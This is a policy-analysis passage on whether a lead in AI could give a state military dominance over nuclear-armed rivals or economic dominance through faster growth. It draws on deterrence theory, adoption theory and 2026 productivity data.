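An AI lead would be hardest to turn into military dominance over a rival with a second-strike nuclear force, which could destroy the leader's cities even after the rival had lost every battle. A leader with far better drones, missiles and intelligence would still have to avoid threatening that rival's survival, unless AI also enabled it to defeat the second-strike force. In that case, few military limits on the leader would remain.

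### Why nuclear weapons limit the leader

Until 1945, an invader generally had to defeat a country's army before it could harm the population at will. Nuclear weapons let a state do that without defeating the army first. In his essay for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points to North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet is fairly safe from invasion, even by the United States.

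Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. An AI leader might therefore get its way over a distant border dispute but still be unable to overthrow its rival's government.

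Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, reach a similar conclusion in an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. They consider whether AI could help an attacker destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once (a "splendid first strike"), cut the rival's leaders off from their forces, or shoot down the missiles the rival fires back.

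A splendid first strike has to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival has 100 submarines, launchers and other hidden targets, and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37 per cent chance of destroying all 100. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.99 per cent chance against each one. In practice the chances are not independent, because one unnoticed software fault could save dozens of targets at once. The attacker could not find such a fault by rehearsing the real operation against the rival's forces, because that would look like the start of a war.

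### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Missile submarines are usually the part of a nuclear force safest from attack. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry up to 200 warheads.

AI might help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, such as sonar, small magnetic disturbances, and satellite radar images of surface wakes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn of a "transparent ocean" in which submarines could no longer hide. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes how a country might achieve this. Radar satellites would look for the wakes of moving submarines, and satellites with lasers would look for stationary ones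 down to about 200 metres. But the lasers need clear weather, and either kind of satellite would reveal a submarine only for a moment. To follow it, the attacker would also need large numbers of underwater drones, which currently have limited range and can't easily operate alone.

The submarine's owner can respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where hostile drones would be easier to find. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that countries worried about the oceans could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, beyond the reach of foreign navies.

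Specialists disagree about how long submarines will stay hidden, partly because their forecasts cover different periods. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI analysis of passive sonar (listening without sending out a pulse) offered a real, though modest, improvement. Stefanick (2025) expects protection to improve faster than detection and submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), which looked ahead to the 2050s, warned that keeping them hidden might become impossible.

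Those dates would mean little if AI greatly sped up research. OpenAI has published a thought experiment in which AI makes undersea sensing advance 10 times as fast from 2030. Sensors otherwise expected in 2055 would then be possible by the middle of 2032, long before a navy could replace its submarines. But someone would still have to manufacture the sensors and spread them across the oceans, and a rival with comparable AI could speed up its own research into hiding submarines.

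Mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry missiles in Russia and China, are a more promising target for AI. American satellites and aircraft already collect more images than analysts can study, and a model trained on photographs from military parades could search those images for launchers. It wouldn't have to pinpoint each truck, because an attacker could use several warheads to cover the area where the truck might be.

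Cheap countermeasures could cancel much of that gain. Suppose AI narrowed the search so far that an attacker needed only two warheads for each of 100 launchers, or 200 in all. If the defender built four convincing decoys for every launcher, the attacker would need 1,000 warheads. The defender could also hang netting over roads or drive the launchers faster. Neither measure requires advanced AI.

### Shooting down the missiles that survive

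An intercontinental missile travels at roughly 20 times the speed of sound and arrives in about 30 minutes. American defences might stop one missile, but a large salvo with decoys would overwhelm them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not one the size of Russia's.

Pimpale argues that AI could make military hardware cheaper by automating the design and office work that make up much of its cost. He expects costs to fall about tenfold by the mid-2030s for the country with the AI lead. In his example, an interceptor that costs $10 million stops a missile that costs $1 million. If the interceptor cost $100,000, defending would be cheaper than attacking.

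But that example requires a hundredfold fall in cost. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile, and decoys cost less than either. Even a tenfold fall would be hard to achieve. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examined, research, development and administration made up about 50 to 70 per cent of spending. Eliminating all of it would make the product only two to three times cheaper. To reach a tenfold fall, the remaining spending, on materials, components, technicians and production engineers, would also have to drop by 68 to 80 per cent. Pimpale gives some reason to think components could become much cheaper. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

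Another disadvantage of space-based interceptors is that they orbit the Earth, so most are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably stop one North Korean missile during its first minutes of flight. At that ratio, a fleet of 50,000 could stop only about 31 missiles launched together from the same region. Even at $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. A mixed system could also attack missiles later in flight, so these figures don't rule out a useful defence, but they show how far costs would have to fall.

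Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, and Fearon suggests that a desperate state might smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities.

### Attacking command systems

A cyberattack on the networks that carry launch orders may be the most plausible way for AI to weaken a nuclear force, since it needs no fleet of satellites or interceptors. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars and aircraft, and some of its software probably has undiscovered faults.

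The attacker would need to disable many separate networks at once, without practising on the real ones. Even if this worked, the attacker might gain only a delay. Fearon points out that a country can restore its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before it does so. Defenders can keep vital systems off outside networks and use random code tables printed on paper. Some also plan for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister for use if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country, and during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

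Such precautions can make war by accident more likely. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was false and did not report it as an attack. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes both the argument that an automatic system could strengthen deterrence by guaranteeing retaliation and the danger that it would act on a false alarm like this one. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

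### Is anything short of perfection useful?

Many academic specialists say a lead in AI would not bring military dominance, because a few surviving warheads would cause more damage than any victory was worth. American policy has long disagreed, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, an approach called damage limitation. For example, if a first strike destroyed 95 per cent of 300 weapons and missile defence stopped 80 per cent of the remainder, three would get through.

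Three nuclear explosions would still be a catastrophe, and in Fearon's 1995 model an attack makes sense only if the cost of war is small enough relative to the stake. But the leader could benefit without attacking. If its rival believed the leader could survive a nuclear war with limited losses, the leader's threats would be more convincing, and the leader might win more of the auctions Fearon describes. Partial success against nuclear forces could therefore give the leader real power, though not dominance.

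### Would superintelligence remove the limits?

Fearon argues that some limits would apply to any intelligence. For instance, no computer could predict a general's private coin toss. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining enough sensor data to find every weapon may be computationally impossible. Fearon's one large exception is an AI that could control the minds of a rival's leaders. This would defeat nuclear deterrence, but he considers it fanciful.

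Those who expect superintelligence to overturn deterrence stress the speed of change more than any one weapon. In the past, states had years to respond to each new threat. The LessWrong post argues that AI-run weapons research could move a country decades ahead, and that nuclear weapons would then mainly give its rival time. Whether the rival could use that time would depend on its own AI. The post judges that the United States probably could not disarm China, which has its own AI and industry, but that Russia and smaller nuclear powers would be in more danger.

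In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions for superintelligence to give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Military capability would have to leap forward very quickly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement, and the superintelligence would have to undermine nuclear deterrence. They show that a race would be extremely dangerous if both conditions held, since a rival would have good reason to attack first. But they assume both conditions for the sake of argument, so their paper is not evidence that superintelligence could defeat a second-strike force.

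Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the size of the lead matters as much as how advanced the leading AI is. A very advanced AI might overwhelm a country that had only today's models, but not one whose AI was only slightly behind.

A simple calculation shows why speed and secrecy matter so much. Suppose the leader needs *a* months to put a new capability into service. Its rival notices after *d* months, counted from the same starting point, and needs another *r* months to make its forces safe again. The rival is exposed for

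*d* + *r* − *a* months,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. A network of ocean sensors might take the leader 60 months to build, and the rival might notice it after 12 and respond within another 36. The rival would then be safe a year before the network was ready. But suppose the leader needed only three months to install software that found launchers in images it already had. If the rival took 24 months to learn of it and 12 to respond, it would be exposed for 33 months.

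Winter-Levy also distinguishes visible construction from invisible analysis. He accepts that very fast progress could open dangerous windows, and cites the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, when the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines. Even then, it never came close to finding every Soviet weapon. A leading country with a secret breakthrough would still have to persuade its president to risk many cities on software that nobody had tested in war.

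Fearon's case is convincing for present forces and gradual progress. It is weaker if progress is very fast and secret, because many of his countermeasures take time. But anyone who claims that superintelligence would win anyway should say which weapons it would find or stop, and how quickly factories could build what it designed.

### What armed forces need besides models

Conventional superiority could still matter a great deal in a limited war. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, in which better targeting might help China disable American bases and ships in the western Pacific. That could decide who controlled Taiwan without giving China control over the United States.

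An army needs much more than a model to gain such superiority. It has to collect data from its own sensors, connect the model to secure networks, buy equipment that can use the results, and train people to know when the model is wrong. It may also have to change its doctrine, the agreed way its units fight. Fearon notes that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm would require factories and thousands of small decisions to become a working force. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

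The political scientist Michael Horowitz explains such differences with his theory of adoption capacity. He argues that a country's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much the armed forces must reorganise. Money helps less when officers must give up familiar roles or branches of the service must share control. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required navies to rethink how they fought. Britain pioneered them, but by the Second World War the United States and Japan had done more to build their fleets around them.

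The country that invents a technology may start using it later than a rival does. Suppose one country obtains a new targeting model six months before another, but takes 36 months to bring it into service while the other takes 24. The follower's forces will have it six months before the leader's. If the leader took 24 months and the follower 36, the leader's forces would have it 18 months earlier.

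Military AI may also help defenders more than attackers. Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to favour the defence on land, because attacking troops have to move and expose themselves. Drones have helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances, although they also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

In 2026 American forces reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the war with Iran to help assess intelligence and identify targets. This suggests that frontier models are now used in military operations, not only for office work, but it does not show that they changed the course of the war. Even without the models, the United States would have had far stronger air forces than Iran. Faster target selection may have allowed more strikes in the first days, when surprise mattered most, but it may also have given staff less time to catch mistakes.

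An investigator would need to compare similar operations planned with and without Claude to credit it with a military effect. Useful measures would be the time from detection to strike, the share of targets correctly identified, civilian deaths, and whether the damage achieved its purpose. The number of targets struck would be a poor substitute. Winter-Levy notes that the United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite its overwhelming technological superiority.

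### Cyber operations as an early test

If an AI lead brings military power, cyber operations should be among the first areas affected, because a hacking tool needs no factory and can be in use within days. In 2026 the best models completed long attacks on the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice. In September OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical, the highest level on the company's scale of cyber risk.

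These are signs of great technical skill, but a military operation is harder than attacking a practice range. Defenders of a real network may notice an intruder, change passwords and disconnect machines. The attacker also has to keep its access secret until the time comes to use it, perhaps for months, and know what will happen when it shuts something down. Results from a range with no human defenders are therefore weak evidence of how long access to a rival's command network would last.

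Defenders can also use AI models to find and repair software faults. If both sides had the same model, they would tend to find the same faults, and a defender who started early could repair many of them before an attack. But an attacker with a much better model could find faults that the defender's model missed. The leader's advantage in cyber operations therefore depends on how much better its model is and how quickly defenders install repairs. Office computers often update themselves within days, but a power station may run old software for years because its operators are reluctant to shut it down.

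Exclusive access to a given level of hacking ability does not seem to last long, since open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking by only four to seven months. A developer that withholds a new model from the public but lets defenders use it gives them roughly that long to prepare. The leader may have a more capable model by then, so it can keep an advantage even though each level of ability becomes widely available within a year. On the hardest tasks, the difference in performance can be much larger than the lag suggests, as the browser tests of Kimi K3 showed.

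Fearon considers the possibility that one side's AI could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications. That would make a conventional attack much easier in the opening days of a war. If both sides were equally good at breaking into each other's networks, neither could be sure that its own weapons would work, and he thinks this might make them slightly more cautious.

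Cyberattacks have rarely forced a government to do what the attacker wanted. Winter-Levy writes that states have a very mixed record of coercing nuclear-armed opponents with cyberattacks, sanctions and propaganda. The target can repair its networks, and the attacker usually reveals its method by using it.

### The American atomic monopoly

The United States has had a monopoly on a revolutionary weapon before. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build its own. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, after only four years, partly because spies had passed on American designs and partly because the Soviet government gave its programme very high priority.

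The American atomic monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet conduct. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although those aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. An airlift kept the city supplied with food and coal, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, while the monopoly still held.

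The American atomic lead had a limited effect partly because it took time to turn into military power. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948, and few aircraft that could deliver them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers led by General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic offensive would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could also have responded by overrunning much of western Europe. By the time the American arsenal was large enough to be devastating, the Soviet Union also had a bomb.

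American leaders also chose not to use their advantage. According to Winter-Levy, they did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and they did not want to start another war.

The American atomic monopoly may have discouraged Stalin from attacking American troops in Germany or shooting down aircraft in the Berlin airlift, but we can't know what he would have done if the United States hadn't had the bomb. Still, the record is evidence against the claim that other countries automatically obey a state with a monopoly on a decisive technology. Of the four explanations of a claimed lead, the atomic case best fits a temporary lead, and this one was not decisive while it lasted.

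An AI monopoly might be shorter than the atomic monopoly was, because software is quicker to copy than a bomb factory. But an AI system might improve many weapons at once and help to design its successor, whereas the first atomic bombs did neither. China also has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1945. Dominating a country that can already retaliate would require an AI lead to bring far more usable power than the atomic monopoly did.

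### Signs that a lead is becoming military power

Better evidence of conversion would come from forces performing against opponents who are trying to defeat them:

| Area | Good evidence of conversion | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | a navy repeatedly tracks quiet submarines for weeks while their crews try to escape | higher accuracy on recorded sonar data |
| Mobile launchers | analysts find nearly all launchers in surprise exercises with new decoys | a model recognises launchers in clear photographs |
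| Missile defence | interceptors stop large salvoes with unfamiliar decoys | one interceptor hits one missile on a known path |
| Conventional forces | units with AI regularly beat similar units without it, and factories supply it in quantity | a contract, a demonstration or a large number of strikes |
| Cyber operations | access to well-defended networks survives attempts to remove it | success on a range without defenders |
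| Political power | a rival gives up something important that it had refused to concede, with no other clear reason | the leader's officials claim to have more influence |

A rival's preparations are harder to interpret. If China built many more mobile launchers or moved its submarines closer to home, its leaders might have learned that American tracking had improved, or they might only fear that it would. The changes would be more informative if they matched a particular threat. For example, if China suddenly began disguising its launchers from radar satellites soon after an American advance in analysing radar images, that would suggest China believed the new method worked.

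## Would a lead in AI bring economic dominance?

Second-strike forces are the main obstacle to military dominance, but they can't stop the country that leads in AI from growing richer. For that country to become economically dominant, AI would have to make its economy grow much faster than its rival's for years, and the statistics from 2026 show little sign of this.

If the leader grows at a yearly rate *a* and the rival at *b*, then over *t* years the leader's size relative to the rival grows by a factor of

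((1 + *a*)/(1 + *b*))^*t*.

If a rival's economy grows at 3 per cent a year, a leader growing at 5 per cent gains about 10 per cent on it in five years, which would hardly change what either country could make the other do. A leader growing at 23 per cent doubles its size relative to the rival in under four years. Both figures assume that the rival never gets the same boost. If the rival began growing at 23 per cent six months after the leader, the leader's gain would stop at about 9 per cent. The length of the leader's head start therefore matters as much as the size of the boost.

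### Why the best adopter may beat the inventor

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that new technology shifts power between countries mainly through widespread use rather than invention. His theory concerns general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have many uses and combine well with other technologies. *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews the theory and includes his reply.

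Ding argues that a technology spreads when a country trains large numbers of ordinary engineers to use it. In Britain's industrial revolution, mechanics' institutes did this with evening lectures. German chemists made many of the famous discoveries of the late 19th century, but the United States applied basic chemical processes across more industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but computers spread faster through the American economy, which then had the productivity boom of the 1990s.

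These shifts took decades. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because China trails in software engineering and in businesses' use of information technology. ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* reports that he rates China's ability to spread technology much lower than the usual view does. If he is right, China might lose ground slowly even if it built the best models. In Fearon's model, such a gradual shift would give China little reason to attack in any one year.

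Daniel Drezner objects that we can recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. Ding replies that researchers can get an early indication by counting how many different kinds of patent mention a technology. David Kang objects that China's size matters more than its skill at adoption, because with four times the American population, China could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that Japan's economy fell back after reaching 71 per cent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, and China's is now at only about 65 per cent.

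The most serious challenge comes from Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. Electricity needed electricians to install it, but if AI systems could redesign a company's work and install themselves, a shortage of engineers would no longer slow adoption, which might then take years instead of the decades Ding describes.

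Fast adoption can also cause losses through accidents and disruption. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country that adopts AI later but handles these problems better could overtake an earlier adopter. Suppose the leader gains 5 units a year from AI and loses 2 to accidents and disruption. A follower that starts two years later, gains the same 5 and loses only 1 will match the leader's total net gain eight years after the leader started.

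### How AI could make growth explosive

At present a country can use its savings to build more machines but not to create more workers, so it eventually runs short of people to operate the machines. AI that could do most jobs would remove this limit. The country could spend its output on more AI labour, which would produce more output. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) defines explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year.

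*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models output as *Y* = *AK*^β, where *A* is the level of technology and *K* is the stock of capital, including AI workers. Doubling *K* multiplies output by 2^β. Doubling research effort also raises *A*, eventually by a factor of 2^0.32 on an estimate from American data. The gain is less than double because new ideas get harder to find. Growth therefore speeds up if β + 0.32 exceeds 1.

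As long as machines need workers, β is about 0.3, and doubling both capital and research raises output by only 54 per cent. If AI could do all the work, β might be close to 1. The same doubling would then raise output by about 150 per cent, leaving more to invest in the next round.

Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30 per cent a year without any new technology, if AI workers were cheap enough. An AI system that did one person's work could cost at most

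$150,000 × *s*^(10/7),

where *s* is the share of output that the country saves and invests. Their rough guess of $15,000 for such a system requires a saving rate of 20 per cent, which is ordinary for a Western country. At $30,000 the rate would have to be about a third. The guess assumes that AI software uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain, which nobody has shown.

The main objection is that the tasks AI can't do would limit economic growth. Suppose AI did 80 per cent of an economy's work for nothing, and the other 20 per cent still needed people. If everyone moved into those remaining jobs, output could rise at most fivefold. That would add about 3 per cent a year to growth if spread over 50 years, but more than 17 per cent if spread over 10. The remaining tasks therefore limit how far an economy can grow, but they don't rule out a decade of growth fast enough to frighten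 a rival.

Regulation could also slow the process, although Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could coordinate well enough to block it for long. They give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of this century. That forecast covers the whole world over 75 years, whereas a window of vulnerability requires one country to pull away from the others within a few years.

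### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the argument to single countries. If output feeds back into growth strongly enough, a larger economy grows faster than a smaller one. Suppose each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, the leader starts out growing at 3 per cent a year, and its rival's economy is 65 per cent as large. After 30 years, the leader is growing at 30 per cent a year and the rival at less than 5 per cent. The leader's economy is then 6.4 times as large as the rival's, up from 1.5 times at the start.

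In this model the advantage comes from having a bigger economy, not better AI. Ding's figure of 65 per cent uses market exchange rates. After adjusting for China's lower prices, economists find that China's economy is already the larger, so under the same equation China would pull away. Anyone using the argument has to explain what limits growth, because that determines which measure of size to use. Market exchange rates are the better guide if the limit is imported equipment, but China's price-adjusted size counts for more if the limit is factories and construction workers.

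Trade weakens the argument further. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the countries that produce the rest would outgrow it by trading with one another. Forethought concludes that the leader would need more than half of world output, which it could reach by first using AI to raise its share or by acting with allies. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

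Forethought considers the spread of technology the strongest objection to the idea that a lead in AI would bring economic dominance. Workers in a German factory might use American AI to learn how to build better robots, but the robots would still be in Germany. To stop this, the American government would have to ban its companies from selling AI services abroad. That would make the United States poorer at first, and foreign customers might buy Chinese AI instead. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to keep technology from spreading.

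In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that leaks would nearly stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the important secrets. This might protect research methods, but it would not stop a foreign customer from taking apart a robot it had bought.

### Acemoglu's estimate and the replies

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by only about 0.55 per cent over a decade. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he still held this view in June 2026.

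We can roughly reproduce the result from inputs listed in *AI Economics* (2026), an analysis on a personal website. AI can help with tasks that account for about 18.5 per cent of wages, but it is cost-effective in only a quarter of them, or 4.6 per cent of wages. In those tasks it saves a quarter of the time, which cuts total labour costs by about 1.2 per cent. Labour receives a little over half of American output, so the gain for the whole economy is about 0.6 per cent.

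Acemoglu took his figures for time savings from experiments in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic's data on how people used Claude in late 2025 suggest that it cut an hour-long task to about six minutes, a saving of 90 per cent. Those data also count only tasks for which people already choose to use AI, so there is no need to assume that using it would be unprofitable for three quarters of them. These two changes raise the estimate 14-fold, to nearly 0.9 points a year. That is probably too high, since people use Claude most where it helps most, and the time they spend checking its answers may not appear in the conversation.

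Other replies give similar figures. In *奇跡か伝説か?*, a post on a Japanese economics blog, himaginary (2025) quotes a paper that used Acemoglu's method with different inputs and found gains of 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, with very little in manual work such as farming. Aghion and Bunel, in *Ignore the doomsayers*, estimated 0.8 to 1.3 points by comparing AI with earlier technological revolutions. These estimates all treat AI as a tool. RAND modelled AI agents that could act independently and copy themselves, and found that adopting them could make the economy grow 3.8 points faster. Dario Amodei projects growth of 10 to 20 per cent a year, according to Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026).

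The table shows what each figure would mean for a rivalry if both countries would otherwise grow at 3 per cent and only the leader benefited from AI:

| Basis | Leader's yearly growth | Gain on rival after 10 years | Years to double relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 3.06% | 0.6% | about 1,200 |
| Aghion and Bunel, high end | 4.3% | 13% | 55 |
| RAND, AI agents | 6.8% | 44% | 19 |
| Amodei, low end | 10% | 93% | 11 |
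| Amodei, high end | 20% | 361% | 4.5 |
| Davidson's threshold for explosive growth | 30% | 926% | 3 |

Even if AI raised American output by 13 per cent over a decade, 20 times Acemoglu's estimate, it would not bring economic dominance. The American economy is already about one and a half times the size of China's at market exchange rates, and that has not allowed Washington to dictate to Beijing. The extra 13 per cent would make it 1.7 times as large. That is an upper limit on America's gain relative to China, because Chinese firms can use models only months behind the best American ones.

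### The economic evidence of 2026

American workers' output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) puts growth since late 2019 at 2.2 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent in the previous business cycle. The 3.6 per cent in that headline is an annualised rate for a single quarter, and Mutikani cautions in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter* that quarterly figures are volatile.

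US productivity growth slowed while companies were adopting more AI, which doesn't fit a simple AI boom. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives revised growth figures of 3.2 per cent for 2024 and 2.3 per cent for 2025. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson had estimated 2.7 per cent for 2025 and saw an effect of AI in it, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He describes a "J-curve", in which companies first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology and see measurable gains only later. That could explain a slowdown, but it also makes the claim of an AI boost hard to test until the later gains arrive or fail to.

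Philip Luck offers a different explanation in CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. Companies kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then let their workforces grow more slowly, which raised output per hour without any new technology. He found that growth in working hours slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted where productivity sped up. Productivity adjusted for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment rose by only 0.07 per cent in the year to early 2026. However, his industry data end in 2024, so they can't show the effect of the much more capable AI agents released since.

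Companies' own reports also suggest that adoption has outpaced results. Nick Bloom and his co-authors surveyed 6,000 executives and found that about 70 per cent of firms used AI, according to a summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance. The executives saw little effect on productivity over the previous three years but expected AI to double productivity growth over the next three. Three quarters of them used AI themselves, for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

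The clearest effect of AI on the American economy so far is the cost of building it. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter, while investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent. Much of this equipment comes from abroad. When a company buys $100 million of imported servers, statisticians add that amount to investment and subtract it as imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing to American output. Data centres have also displaced house building.

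China has the world's largest manufacturing sector and installs about half of all new industrial robots, which would help it if the main gains came from using AI to make and move physical goods. Chinese factories could therefore gain more from AI even if American offices were well ahead in using chatbots. Forethought accepts that China could rise above half of world output if it led in AI and superintelligence required a huge industrial build-out.

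### Observations that would separate the accounts

A useful test would first remove the effect of investment. If workers' skills do not change, growth in output per hour equals growth in total factor productivity plus capital's share of income times growth in capital per hour. Capital's share in the United States is about 47 per cent. If data centres and other investment raised capital per hour by 3 per cent in a year, that would add 1.4 points to growth in output per hour. If output per hour grew by 2.1 per cent that year, better technology and everything else would account for only 0.7 points.

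The remaining growth would have to outpace both China's growth and the earlier American trend. If the gap widened because of a Chinese property slump, that would not be evidence about AI. Comparing the United States with other countries that use American models would also help. If German productivity rose as fast as American productivity, AI would be making both countries richer without giving the United States much power over Germany or China.

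If Ding is right, growth should rise by a percentage point or two over many years, and it should rise most in countries with plenty of engineers who can apply AI. If the explosive-growth account is right, growth should keep speeding up, and firms with few engineers should gain almost as much as firms with many. A rise in American productivity growth to 3 per cent would fit either account. Output growth that rose each year and stayed well above the late-1990s rate of 5 per cent would be very hard to reconcile with Ding's account.

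AI companies' revenue is weak evidence of explosive growth because it measures what customers pay rather than what they gain. The amount of code that programmers write with AI is also weak evidence unless they release more software that people use. A fall in the time factories need to double their output of robots would be better evidence, since AI labour can't expand the physical economy without machines to do the work.

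## Could a government recognise a genuine window in time?

A government could probably detect the resources behind a rival's AI lead in time to react, but it might miss the advance that made the lead decisive. Large data centres take years to build and are hard to hide, but a better training method or a new way of finding submarines could stay secret until its owner used it.

### What outsiders can see

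Satellite images and customs records show much of a rival's computing power, and electricity use gives a separate estimate of each data centre's size. Anyone can test a released model, and outsiders can also examine the parameters of China's open-weight models.

Much less is known about what happens inside the buildings. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run automated researchers, and the three look alike from above. Military uses are also hard to pick out. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in an essay in Kreps and colleagues' collection, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often identical in function. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel whose members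 mark their military systems or run them on distinct hardware, but this would reveal little about a member that cheated.

China may see more of American AI progress than the United States sees of China's. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that lax security at American companies makes them easier to spy on than Chinese ones. American analysts, however, learn more from China's open releases than Chinese analysts learn from American ones. Either advantage could disappear if American companies improved their security or Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models.

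Satellites will also become less useful for detecting any fixed level of capability. If the compute needed for a given result falls sixfold a year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 2,800 in two years. A site of that size would be easy to overlook among ordinary data centres.

### Why the decisive evidence may stay hidden

Evidence about chips and buildings mainly helps an analyst judge whether a lead will last. Whether the leader can turn it into a military advantage, and whether the rival can offset it, depends on military work that both governments keep secret.

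The owner of a decisive capability often has a reason to hide it. A navy that learned to track every enemy submarine would lose much of its advantage if the enemy found out and changed its patrols. A weapon can deter only if the other side knows about it, so governments are more likely to show off advantages that still work after disclosure. Companies are a partial exception because they advertise their models' abilities to customers.

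AI Frontiers describes two ways American officials might misread the evidence. They might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design because they were counting chips. The article therefore recommends watching algorithms, model designs, data efficiency, energy and the movement of talented researchers as well as hardware.

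Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations. But a month earlier, DeepSeek had published a report giving the design and training cost of R1's base model. Officials had either not read the report or not understood what it implied, and more spying would not have fixed either problem.

### Kreps on the ambiguous period

Sarah Kreps's case for a faster, more open race starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. States that can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones assume the worst. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba. She thinks rivals' AI capabilities are even harder to judge, because AI has no equivalent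 of a missile count.

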